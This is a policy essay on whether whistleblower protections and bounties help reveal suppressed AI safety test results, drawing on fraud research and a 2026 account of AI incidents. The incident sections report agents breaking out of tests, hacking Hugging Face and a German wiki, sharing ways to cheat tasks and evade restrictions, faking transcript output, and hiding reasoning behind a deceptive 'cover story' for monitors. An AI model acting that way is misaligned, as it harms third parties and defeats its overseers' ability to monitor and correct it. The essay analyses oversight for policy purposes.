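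Beri and Baker drew partly on 30 whistleblower cases from 1978 to 2020 for their advice on an AI bounty. They selected the cases at random from two public lists, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. They typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews and press reports. The cases span 15 industries, and almost three-quarters are American.

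At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, often mixed with others. At least a third had a grudge, and 27 per cent had a financial motive. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, depending on whether the unclear cases are counted. Reporting harmed the careers of roughly half but helped at least 17 per cent. Erin Brockovich, who exposed pollution by a Californian utility, earned $2.5 million and became a well-known campaigner.

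Half of the 30 first reported inside the organisation and half outside it, but at least 83 per cent made their last report to an outsider. All six named whistleblowers AIWI studied first reported internally, so the even split in first reports may not hold generally.

These figures cover only people who spoke up and became known for it, so they can't show why those people spoke when others didn't. Suppose 100 employees discover wrongdoing and 30 report it, 26 of them for moral reasons. If 61 of the 70 who stayed silent had the same moral concerns, the rate is 87 per cent in both groups, and moral concern does not explain who reported. Beri and Baker tried to reduce this problem by collecting information on colleagues who had kept quiet, but they found too little to publish.

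Choosing famous cases distorts the figures too. A dismissal or a death threat makes a good news story, so the sample may exaggerate how common retaliation is. But the people with most to fear may never have reported, which would make the sample understate it. Only 13 per cent sought anonymity, probably because anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous. The finding that 27 per cent had a financial motive is also hard to interpret, because only four of the 30 used a procedure that could have paid them.

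### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Starting with the wrongdoing and finding out who exposed it is more informative. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, used shareholder lawsuits to identify 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They excluded lawsuits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had exposed the alleged fraud. For the energy company Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive the press usually calls the whistleblower.

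Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds that companies did not reveal themselves, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the SEC. They attribute the difference to how easily each group finds evidence, since employees come across it in their ordinary work, whereas a regulator has to look for it.

"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" tests whether money matters by comparing health care with other industries. Health-care employees are more likely to qualify for a reward under the False Claims Act, because the US government pays for much health care. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent elsewhere. The gap remained after adjusting for how heavily the government regulated each industry and how many layers of management its companies had.

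A smaller share of lawsuits in health care ended in dismissal or a settlement below $3 million. This suggests that the rewards did not mainly attract false accusations, which should have led to more weak lawsuits. The evidence about false tips is only indirect, because shareholders rather than whistleblowers filed the lawsuits.

The comparison also included only 27 employee whistleblowers, and health care differs from other industries in ways the researchers may not have measured. Three whistleblowers whose False Claims Act cases had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, and a modest bounty might have a much smaller effect.

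Dyck and colleagues found no sign that legal protection had worked. After Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, the share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18 to 13 per cent. The researchers suggest that a law protecting someone's current job does little about ostracism or missed promotions, and nothing if the fraud bankrupts the company. Of the employees in the sample whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had been fired, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

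The fall in employees' share from 18 to 13 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems. The shares must add up to 100 per cent, and the auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 per cent over the same period, so the employees' share could have fallen even if they came forward as often as before. The data also end about two years after the act passed, when many workers may not have known about their new rights.

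### Fraud that nobody detects

According to Chicago Booth's *Do whistleblowing laws work*, the researchers Berger and Lee don't think a rise in tips or in detected fraud shows whether companies are committing less fraud, because nobody knows how much goes undetected. Supporters of the SEC's bounty programme often cite the number of tips, which rose steadily to a total of more than 52,000 in the first ten years. A bounty that frightened companies into obeying the law might even lead to fewer true tips.

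The economist Leder-Luis combined claims from 1999 to 2016 under Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, with data on whistleblowers' lawsuits, and examined four kinds of fraud. whistleblower.law's *New Economic Study*, a law firm's summary of the research, puts the government's savings at ten times the settlements. The firm has an interest in such lawsuits, and the four kinds of fraud may not represent the rest. Even so, the finding suggests that counting only the money recovered can badly understate the value of a true report.

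### What reporting costs

For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 people who had reported drug companies. Half described stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia. Bankhead (2010), summarising the interviews, lists job loss, financial ruin and divorce among the common consequences, and notes that cases could drag on for years with little support from the legal system.

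The interviewees gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, even though they stood to gain a share of any money recovered. They had an obvious reason to describe themselves this way, but if they were being honest, a large reward doesn't always replace moral motives. The interviews can't show whether these people would have sued without the reward, or how many of their colleagues considered the likely consequences and stayed silent.

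In *What Happens After Whistleblowing?*, Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on the period after a report and found that it often involves significant harm.

Stronger protection may also lower pay for employees who never report anything. Cho, Rhee and Kretschmer, in *Protected but Punished?*, found that companies with a history of misconduct may cut wages after a whistleblower law becomes stronger, and they trace most of the effect to secrecy terms such as non-disclosure agreements. These companies may have been paying extra for silence and stopped when the law made it harder to buy. An AI company that pays its staff partly in equity might instead grant them fewer shares.

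### Reports inside the company

Most research on rewards concerns reports to the government, but companies hear many complaints first. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies that received more reports had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and the fines and settlements were smaller.

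Stubben and Welch (2018) argue in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, a summary of their work, that a high number of reports is a sign that management is trying to deal with problems before they reach court. Many managers would instead see a busy hotline as a sign of trouble. The hotline itself may not be what prevents lawsuits, since a well-run company might both encourage complaints and break fewer laws. The data came from a single hotline provider, NAVEX, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, so they exclude companies that never bought such a service.

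A hotline may also do little unless management acts on the reports it receives. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which misconduct spread quickly when participants had no reporting system or didn't use the one they had. The system deterred misconduct once punishment was both severe and certain. The paper warns that companies could make matters worse by preaching zero tolerance without practising it. A frontier developer would run that risk if its executives heard a safety warning and still kept to the launch date.

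### False reports in the laboratory

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can control whether wrongdoing occurs, so they can count how many people saw it and kept quiet and how many reported wrongdoing that never happened. Outside the laboratory, they rarely know either number.

A 2023 paper by Niklas Wallmeier is mainly about a new experiment that tested protection, though it also discusses earlier experiments. Beri and Baker cite it as a review showing that rewards increase reporting. In 2016, 147 students in Hamburg played a game in groups of three, as a manager, an employee and a bystander. The manager could embezzle money at the bystander's expense, and the employee could report the manager whether or not the manager had embezzled any. The manager could then either take some of the employee's own money or cooperate by sending the employee money, which the experimenters tripled and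 the employee could share.

In some groups, immunity prevented the manager from taking money from an employee who had filed a report, true or false. In some groups, anonymity hid the report until the manager had decided whether to cooperate. The table gives the share of each kind of decision.

| | No protection | Anonymity | Immunity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee would report real embezzlement | 72% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
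| Employee would report an innocent manager | 13% | 22% | 31% | 54% |
| Manager embezzled | 41% | 32% | 24% | 8% |
| Manager cooperated with the employee | 30% | 34% | 26% | 17% |

Immunity clearly increased true reports, while the effect of anonymity alone was too uncertain to support a conclusion. With both protections in place, embezzlement almost disappeared and employees reported every remaining case. But more than half of the employees were willing to accuse an innocent manager, since a report guaranteed they would keep their money. Managers also became less willing to cooperate.

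The proportion of true reports therefore fell sharply, from roughly three-quarters without protection to about one in seven with both kinds of protection, partly because there was so little embezzlement left to report. A regulator who judged the rules by that proportion would have called them a failure, although they had prevented most of the wrongdoing. In the game, a false report wasted 10 units of money, while undetected embezzlement caused a net loss of 40.

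Real employees would probably lie less often than these students did. The game had no penalty for a false report and no lasting reputation to damage, and the players earned about €10 each. The experiment also assumed that an authority would investigate every report and always reach the right answer.

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, in *Whistleblower Protection*, dropped the assumption that every report leads to an investigation. In their experiment, protection again increased reports of misbehaviour, but it also brought in unfounded claims. This gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence. The problem was smaller when employees needed facts, rather than just a belief, to qualify for protection. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act and California's SB 53 fall between these two standards because they require an employee's belief to be reasonable.

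Requiring more evidence would reduce false claims in AI too, but it would exclude some true ones. A tester who saw an alarming result and then lost access to the files might have nothing to show an agency.

Legislators can also punish lying directly. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* presents an economic model in which larger rewards require tougher penalties for fraudulent reports, and the scheme depends on courts seldom making mistakes. The paper also notes that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem for several American programmes, despite frequent claims that rewards encourage them.

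### When payment discourages people

Psychologists and economists use the term "crowding out" for cases where payment weakens a person's moral reasons for doing something. An employee who would report a danger out of duty might feel that, with a bounty, they would be selling the report.

In a laboratory experiment described in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo found that financial rewards made participants significantly more likely to report law-breaking that benefited a company at the public's expense. The researchers also let some participants expect social approval or disapproval, and the money did not substantially weaken the motives this created.

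A field experiment in Afghanistan gave a more troubling result. For *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* (2022), Fiorin worked with the country's education ministry to survey 2,040 employees at 151 schools by phone, asking in confidence which colleagues had been absent. Inspectors making surprise visits had found about 18 per cent of staff missing. Fiorin offered some employees a payment for each absent colleague they named. Separately, he told some that the ministry might see their answers and punish the absentees, and promised others that it would not.

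Fiorin offered some employees money for reports. When colleagues might be punished, 10 per cent of these employees reported someone, compared with 15 per cent of those offered nothing. When the reports were harmless, the offer raised the share from 6 to 12 per cent. Many employees were evidently unwilling to take money for hurting a colleague, though they would take it for information. In a later survey at the schools, 58 per cent of respondents approved of unpaid reporting, while 69 per cent had reservations about paid reporting.

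The payments did not make the reports less accurate. Colleagues whom inspectors had found absent were three times as likely as others to be reported, whether or not the informant was paid. Three-quarters of the participants thought reporting might get them into trouble, and they reported less often than the rest.

Fiorin suggests several reasons why his results differ from those of Butler and colleagues. The Afghan employees named people they worked with every day, often in small communities, while the laboratory participants reported strangers. The payments were also worth only a few hours' wages, and a much larger reward might have outweighed the moral objection, as it may have for the health-care employees in the American fraud cases.

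### The British regulators' case against rewards

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, advised against bounties in 2014, partly because of a lack of evidence from the US. According to their *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), much of their research consisted of a visit to US agencies in autumn 2013 and a staff member's secondment to the SEC. The SEC's programme was then very new, and the regulators reported that no more than a handful of people had been eligible for an award, so it was too early to expect much evidence either way.

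The regulators' practical objections have held up better. Fewer than 1 per cent of the whistleblowing cases they handled led to a fine. Most useful reports prompted supervisors to look into a company and correct a problem, so a bounty based on fines would have paid almost none of the people who helped. The regulators also worried that a court might doubt a witness who stood to gain from a conviction, and that someone might lure others into a crime to report it.

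A rise in American tips is weak evidence by itself that rewards bring out more reports. Britain's FCA paid no rewards, yet the number of whistleblowing cases it recorded rose by 55 per cent in 2012 and by another 42 per cent in 2013.

Official opinion in the UK has since moved towards rewards. Law360's *Whistleblower Rewards May Soon Materialize In UK* reports that the FCA had begun discussing them with the government and other agencies. The head of the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes complex fraud and bribery, had proposed paying at American levels. The tax authority now has a new scheme, described in National Law Review, under which an informant can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the tax collected if the information brings in at least £1.5 million.

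On 12 October 2026 the UK government opened a consultation on whistleblowing rules and a proposed reward scheme for the Serious Fraud Office (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026, *Whistleblowing*). The scheme would reward information that led to a company's conviction (Hodge, 2026, *UK backs SFO proposal to reward whistleblowers to curb economic crimes*). The change of policy is not itself evidence that rewards work, and lawyers quickly warned that the plan could backfire (Ward-Brennan, 2026, *'Moral hazard'*).

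### Which findings apply to AI safety

The finding most likely to hold in AI is that people often suffer for reporting. Interviews, famous cases and fraud lawsuits all include many people who lost jobs or careers, and those losses don't depend much on what the person reported. Protection is therefore worth having for the sake of those who report. It is less certain to bring out many more reports, because the clearest gains come from a game in which protection always worked, while an AI employee would have to trust a court to provide it, possibly years later.

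The best evidence for rewards applies mainly where an AI company has broken a law that carries a large penalty. Health-care employees were reporting fraud against a government that could recover its money, and a few became very rich. SB 53's fines are too small to pay for such rewards, and the lawful-release variant of the suppressed cyber test involves no fine. None of these researchers tested a reward for reporting a danger when no law had been broken. A fixed prize for such reports might work, but whoever introduced it would be the first to really test it.

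The Afghan result could point either way for AI employees. A tester who reports a suppressed result accuses a company rather than a named colleague, which may feel less like a betrayal. But colleagues often own shares in the company, and a fine or a delayed release would cost them money. Some testers might object less to compensation for their own lost equity than to a prize. Researchers could get a first indication cheaply by surveying AI staff about both offers.

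False reports are harder to identify when the reported harm has not happened. The reports in the experiments were about whether a manager had already embezzled money. If a tester warns that a model could cripple a power grid and no attack follows, the tester may have been wrong, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. Test records can show whether a company suppressed a result, so the evidence on false reports applies better to accusations of suppression than to predictions of danger.

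AI employees may also have less time to report than the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied. At least two-thirds of those whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which was often soon enough to matter because the wrongdoing typically went on for about three years. AI developers can release a model within weeks of a warning, as OpenAI did with Astra. A tester who took several months to decide would then be too late to stop the release, but could still help to get a dangerous model withdrawn.

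## Whether insiders can reliably reveal suppressed test results

Most of the studies from older industries were about whether people who know about wrongdoing report it. Whistleblowing about a suppressed AI test can also fail because nobody notices the danger, or because the official who receives the report cannot judge it.

### Five conditions for a successful report

An insider can reveal a suppressed result only if they know about it, see that it matters, are willing to speak and have a safe channel for reporting it. The report must then reach someone who understands it and can act on it. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

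Willingness to speak depends heavily on how many people know. If n people know the result and each speaks with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one speaks is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each witness independently has a 10 per cent chance of speaking (q = 0.1), the chance that at least one speaks is 27 per cent with three witnesses and 65 per cent with ten. Reaching 95 per cent would take 29 witnesses.

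The assumption that witnesses decide independently is doubtful, because colleagues have signed similar contracts, own shares in the same company and watched the same three people lose their jobs in October 2026. If all ten witnesses always make the same choice, the chance that at least one speaks falls to 10 per cent, as if only one person knew. Partial dependence is probably more realistic. Suppose each witness has a 2 per cent chance of speaking in a company where staff are frightened and an 18 per cent chance in one where they are relaxed, and that the two kinds of company are equally common. The average is still 10 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the ten speaks is about 52 per cent overall, and only 18 per cent where staff are frightened.

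The example now includes invented figures for the other conditions: a 90 per cent chance that someone knows the result, a 70 per cent chance that the staff who know it recognise its importance, an 80 per cent chance that a willing witness finds a safe channel, and a 50 per cent chance that the recipient acts on the report. The table shows the chance that all the conditions are met, and how much two reforms would raise it.

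| | Ten witnesses | Three witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| No reform | 16% | 7% |
| Each witness is twice as likely to speak | 22% | 12% |
| The recipient acts on 90% of reports | 30% | 12% |

If ten people know about a suppressed result, one of them will probably report it even without a bounty, so a more competent recipient helps more than a bounty that doubles each person's willingness to report. If only three people know, the two reforms help about equally. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a legislature could spend a great deal on rewards and still learn little if nobody competent reads the reports.

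At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the company's full Risk Report. By the same formula, even if each had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a misleading public version, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one did. Sharing the full report this widely protects only against changes made after it was written.

### Why there may be fewer witnesses

Companies have good security reasons to limit who sees a dangerous result, and a company that has just had a leak will probably restrict access further. Each restriction leaves fewer people who could report the result.

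The number of witnesses also varies between models. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, called Model 2, that its staff used heavily for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Many employees would notice if such a model behaved strangely, but far fewer people may ever use an experimental model. When outside investigators asked to question the unreleased OpenAI model that did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research.

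Automation could remove witnesses altogether. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in September it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". If AI agents run a test, read the transcripts and write the summary, humans might never see the raw result.

Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to read the transcripts they studied, many of which were millions of words long. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. If a developer's employees relied on similar summaries, they might read a mild account of an alarming result and have nothing to report, even though nobody had decided to suppress it. Automation can also help, because software can monitor far more activity than people can, but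 a person still has to take its alerts seriously.

No reward can lead an employee to reveal the result of a test the company never ran. The employee can still report the omission if the company's published safety framework promised the test and the test schedule doesn't include it. But if the framework leaves the choice of tests to the company's judgement, the employee has only an opinion that the company should have tested more thoroughly.

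### How AI incidents became public in 2026

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to announce the July 2026 break-in. Willison (2026) reconstructed the events in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, using a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found while investigating its own systems. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were the attackers. If this account is right, no employee could have reported OpenAI's responsibility before Hugging Face went public, because nobody at OpenAI knew.

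Staff had seen warning signs, though. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using such a board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

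The staff on call knew about the activity but did not realise how much it mattered. Legal protection and bounties do little in such cases, since people don't blow the whistle on something they consider minor. A rule requiring staff to report every escape from a test environment to a senior safety officer would help more, and OpenAI has promised to centralise its incident response. The two employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring did see a danger, but the executives did not act on it.

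The initial disclosure was also incomplete. In late July, OpenAI said that its agents had breached other services (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other*). In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during tests. One public incident apparently led other companies to disclose theirs, which no insider had revealed.

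Outside researchers revealed the next OpenAI incident. In late August, a group including Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, was searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI activity when it found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. The agents had used the site since May to share ways to cheat on tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. About half had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and server logs pointed to cloud computers that OpenAI sometimes uses. Geo News' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), a Reuters report, made the findings public on 4 September.

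Insiders provided information that the researchers could not have learned from the website. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet. Four said that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false and said it had disclosed relevant incidents. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) reported that the company did admit its incident reporting needed to improve. By late September the public had also learned of incidents involving an Australian Medicare site and the websites of US government agencies. Koch et al. quote Altman as saying of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

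OpenAI was much quicker to disclose that Astra might have "critical" cyber ability. It told Axios in August that it was slowing the model's release for that reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Because OpenAI had announced the finding and acted on it, an insider had little to add.

| Matter | Who made it public | How late |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 5 days after agents could run code on its servers |
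| Warning signs that OpenAI staff saw in late May | OpenAI, in its technical report | About 3 months |
| Takeover of the German wiki | Outside researchers, through Reuters | About 4 months after it began |
| Possible "critical" cyber ability in Astra | OpenAI | 1 day after the company's conclusion |
| Hacking of real systems by Anthropic's and Meta's models | The companies themselves | In the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in |

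No whistleblower's report to an agency is known to have revealed the facts in any of these cases. But the table can't show how often insiders succeed. California keeps reports to its Attorney General confidential, so some may have led to inquiries that aren't public. The table also omits results that companies successfully suppressed.

### General alarm and specific results

AI employees gave many public warnings in 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI, according to Fortune (2026). Neither event is known to have revealed a suppressed test result.

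Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September reached the most people. In an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he said that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. On 5 October Coxon told the New York City Council that the companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes" (*‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower*, Jamaica Observer, 2026).

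These warnings have some credibility because they come from people who work on the technology, and Hubinger's came from a senior employee criticising his own employer's readiness. But to investigate, an official would need to know which model was dangerous, which test showed it, what the result was and what the company had told outsiders. A general warning includes none of these details. It may be a sound judgement based largely on public evidence, in which case the company has not hidden anything.

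The November reports are closer to a specific disclosure. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people who described internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some also said the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or given human monitors a deceptive "cover story".

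That last claim describes a dangerous finding but omits the model, the test and how often it happened. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither reply addressed the hidden reasoning. An agency with the power to demand documents could still follow up on the article by asking both companies for every test in which a model had concealed its reasoning.

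The willingness of two dozen people to talk may be weak evidence that three people who saw a particular test result would report it. An employee who voices a general fear could be any of thousands, but quoting a test transcript narrows the possible sources to those who had seen it. The details that make a report useful to an investigator therefore also help the company work out who made it.

### Who could judge a test result

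If the tester in the suppressed cyber test sends a detailed report to a state attorney general, that office can obtain documents and sue. After the Hugging Face break-in, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other attorneys general asked the company to preserve its records. But an office staffed mainly by lawyers may not be able to tell whether the jailbreak was trivial or extraordinary. The SEC is good at checking statements to investors against internal documents, but it has the same difficulty if the dispute is about what a model can do.

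The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, could very likely judge the tester's transcripts. It found and documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and put malicious code into an open-source project (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)). But it relies on developers' cooperation and can't fine them.

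The EU's AI Office has legal powers and a small technical staff, but its powers may not cover the most important models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that Europe's rules may not apply to the internal model that OpenAI blamed for the breach.

Members of Congress are among the protected recipients in the proposed federal act, but a single member can't usually force a company to answer. Koch and his co-authors write that OpenAI refused to answer members who asked about other incidents. A member who receives a good report may only be able to publicise it or pass it on.

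Governments could have one office receive the report and protect the reporter's identity, a technical institute examine the evidence, and an agency with legal powers demand whatever is missing. The office would need secure systems because it would be handling attack methods. The process would also need an agreed deadline because the model might be about to launch. The tester can help non-specialists use the report by listing the relevant documents, their dates and who received them.

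### Suppression or honest disagreement

The recipient of a report also has to work out whether the company hid a danger or its experts sincerely disagreed about one. Careful testers can disagree about what the same scores mean under a procedure like OpenAI's, which ends in a holistic judgement. If an agency treated every overruled tester as a victim of suppression, it would punish companies for internal debate.

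An agency can check a tester's report by repeating the test, but the result may be inconclusive. Suppose the model completed the attack in 6 of 20 attempts at the company and in 2 of 20 at the agency. The agency might conclude that the tester exaggerated. But if the model's true success rate were the same in both tests, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly a quarter of the time. The agency would need more attempts, the same version of the model, and the same tools and prompts. The tester may be the only person willing to explain how the original test was set up.

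An agency can often judge whether a company described its evidence accurately more easily than whether the finding was dangerous. In the cyber test, it can check whether the company told the public that the test found no serious ability while its internal report recorded working attacks. It does not have to decide whether those attacks would cripple a power grid. Other signs of suppression would be a threshold that the company raised after seeing the score, a failed test dropped from the public report without explanation, or a message telling staff not to write the result down. A company that published the scores, explained why it thought them harmless and mentioned the tester's objection would have a strong defence, even if it later proved wrong.

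The OpenAI incidents raise both kinds of question. The decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue looks like a mistake of judgement, and nothing in the published account suggests that the staff on call were hiding it. On the German wiki, researchers found attempts to tamper with the website. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, called this attempted hacking. OpenAI disputed that description, and people can honestly disagree about it. But whether OpenAI's officials knew about the agents for weeks and kept quiet is a question of fact that dated messages could answer.

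### What auditors and victims can find

Victims can report an incident without the developer's permission or the courage an insider needs. Hugging Face had no confidentiality agreement covering the attack on its servers, and its users needed to know about it. But it could not see where the agents had come from, or that they had also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. Some victims don't recognise what has happened. The wiki's moderator began deleting the agents' pages in June, more than two months before the researchers traced them to OpenAI. A suppressed test has no victim to report it until someone uses the dangerous ability, and by then it is too late for a warning.

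Researchers who search the internet are also free to publish, but they can find only what leaves public traces, and the tester's results in the cyber case would leave none.

Investigators whom the company lets in can see much more. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board during the break-in and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked some of the recorded output. An employee who had read only a few of those transcripts could easily have missed the scale of the attack and the faked records.

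The investigators' access also had limits. OpenAI chose the period they would examine and could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the visit. It initially planned only a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators substantially revised their report after OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data. They could not study whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it had investigated the break-in, or whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere. They disclosed all this and praised OpenAI for setting an excellent precedent.

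The last exclusion mattered because the German wiki was a similar incident. The investigators' report came out on 26 August, nine days before Reuters published the wiki story, and OpenAI officials had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks by then. An employee who knew could have told the investigators to ask for a wider scope.

METR wants future investigators to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved, according to The Decoder. With that access, an evaluator could repeat a disputed test and rely less on data the company had selected, but would still need to know that the test existed. Insiders can identify a test the company left out, describe an unrecorded meeting, or explain that a vague sentence in a public report replaced a worrying one. An auditor can then check their claims.

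Using both audits and employee reports also makes detection less dependent on either. If an audit has a 30 per cent chance of finding a suppressed result and the ten-witness chain above has a 16 per cent chance, at least one will succeed about 41 per cent of the time, provided they fail for unrelated reasons. The chance would be higher if employees could talk freely to auditors, but neither the proposed federal act nor California's SB 53 protects such conversations. Legislators could protect employees who talk to evaluators who have agreed to keep what they hear confidential and to report serious findings to a named agency.

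## The cost to trust inside AI companies

Insiders can report only what their employers let them see and what their colleagues write down. Both depend on people sharing information that could hurt them and trusting the recipients not to misuse it. A manager takes that risk by letting safety staff read raw test results, an engineer by writing in an email that the safeguards won't hold, and a company by letting outside evaluators examine its internal systems. If protections and bounties made people less willing to take these risks, everyone could end up knowing less about dangerous models.

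### How whistleblowing could erode candour

The argument is that because the laws aim to make reports to outsiders more likely, managers begin to see every tester as a possible informant. They show results to fewer people and ask staff to discuss problems by phone. With fewer people reading the results and less written down, the company misses dangers it would once have caught, so whistleblowers cannot report them either.

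Suppose the company in the suppressed cyber test builds another model after the tester has gone to the authorities. This time the testers present their results orally to two executives. An engineer on another team knows how to block the jailbreak they found but never hears about it, so the company releases the model with a flaw it could have fixed.

This argument applies mainly to companies that would have handled most findings properly, because a company determined to hide a result would have kept it to a few people anyway.

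### Signs of narrowed access at AI companies

Managers expect reports from AI whistleblowers, and law firms already publish advice on how to prepare for them. There is much less evidence that managers respond by restricting employees' access to information. Anthropic's 2026 policy gives its full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, even though California law already protected those employees if they reported violations to the state. But Anthropic is only one company, and it could change its policy.

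Developers also harm themselves when they shut out staff they can't easily replace. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) describes researchers who publicly criticise their employers' decisions and have considerable freedom to discuss their work. The most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A contract red-teamer has no such bargaining power, and a company could cut their access without anyone outside noticing.

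Some technology companies have gone further and removed whole teams. Platformer describes a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter in which the company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, then loses interest and cuts their funding. Some of these employees speak out, and the company eliminates the team in a reorganisation. Speaking out may have contributed to the removals, but the funding cuts came first, so the teams might have disappeared even if everyone had kept quiet.

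One report does not seem to prevent later ones. In at least 67 per cent of the 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied, the organisation had already faced another whistleblower, and in at least 53 per cent it faced another afterwards. However, most of these organisations had more than 10,000 employees, and an AI developer could more easily keep a test result within a team of five than a large government agency could hide a whole programme.

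The clearest example of a disclosure hurting safety work is the leak behind The Information's September article on the design of Astra. Korbak and colleagues, the three dismissed safety researchers, say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to jointly limit hard-to-monitor designs. They don't explain how, but companies negotiating such limits have to share something about their plans with one another, and may hesitate if the details could reach the press. The public also learned of a real safety concern from the article. A confidential report to a competent agency could have raised that concern with less damage to the negotiations.

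### Candour in medicine and aviation

Hospitals depend on staff to admit mistakes. In the 1990s, the researcher Amy Edmondson compared medication errors in eight hospital units and found that the units with better leadership had more recorded errors. She attributed this to nurses there feeling safe enough to report them. A regulator who punished the units with the most recorded errors would therefore have punished those where staff were most open about mistakes. An agency regulating AI could make the same mistake by treating a developer with many dangerous findings as more reckless than one with few.

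Fear that outsiders will use written records can also stop people writing things down. In January 2018 the High Court in London ruled that Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor, should be struck off the medical register over the death of a six-year-old boy. An appeal court reversed the decision that August. Many British doctors believed that prosecutors had used Bawa-Garba's written reflections on the case, although the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors, said the reflections had not been part of the evidence at the trial. Some doctors said they would stop writing honest reflections.

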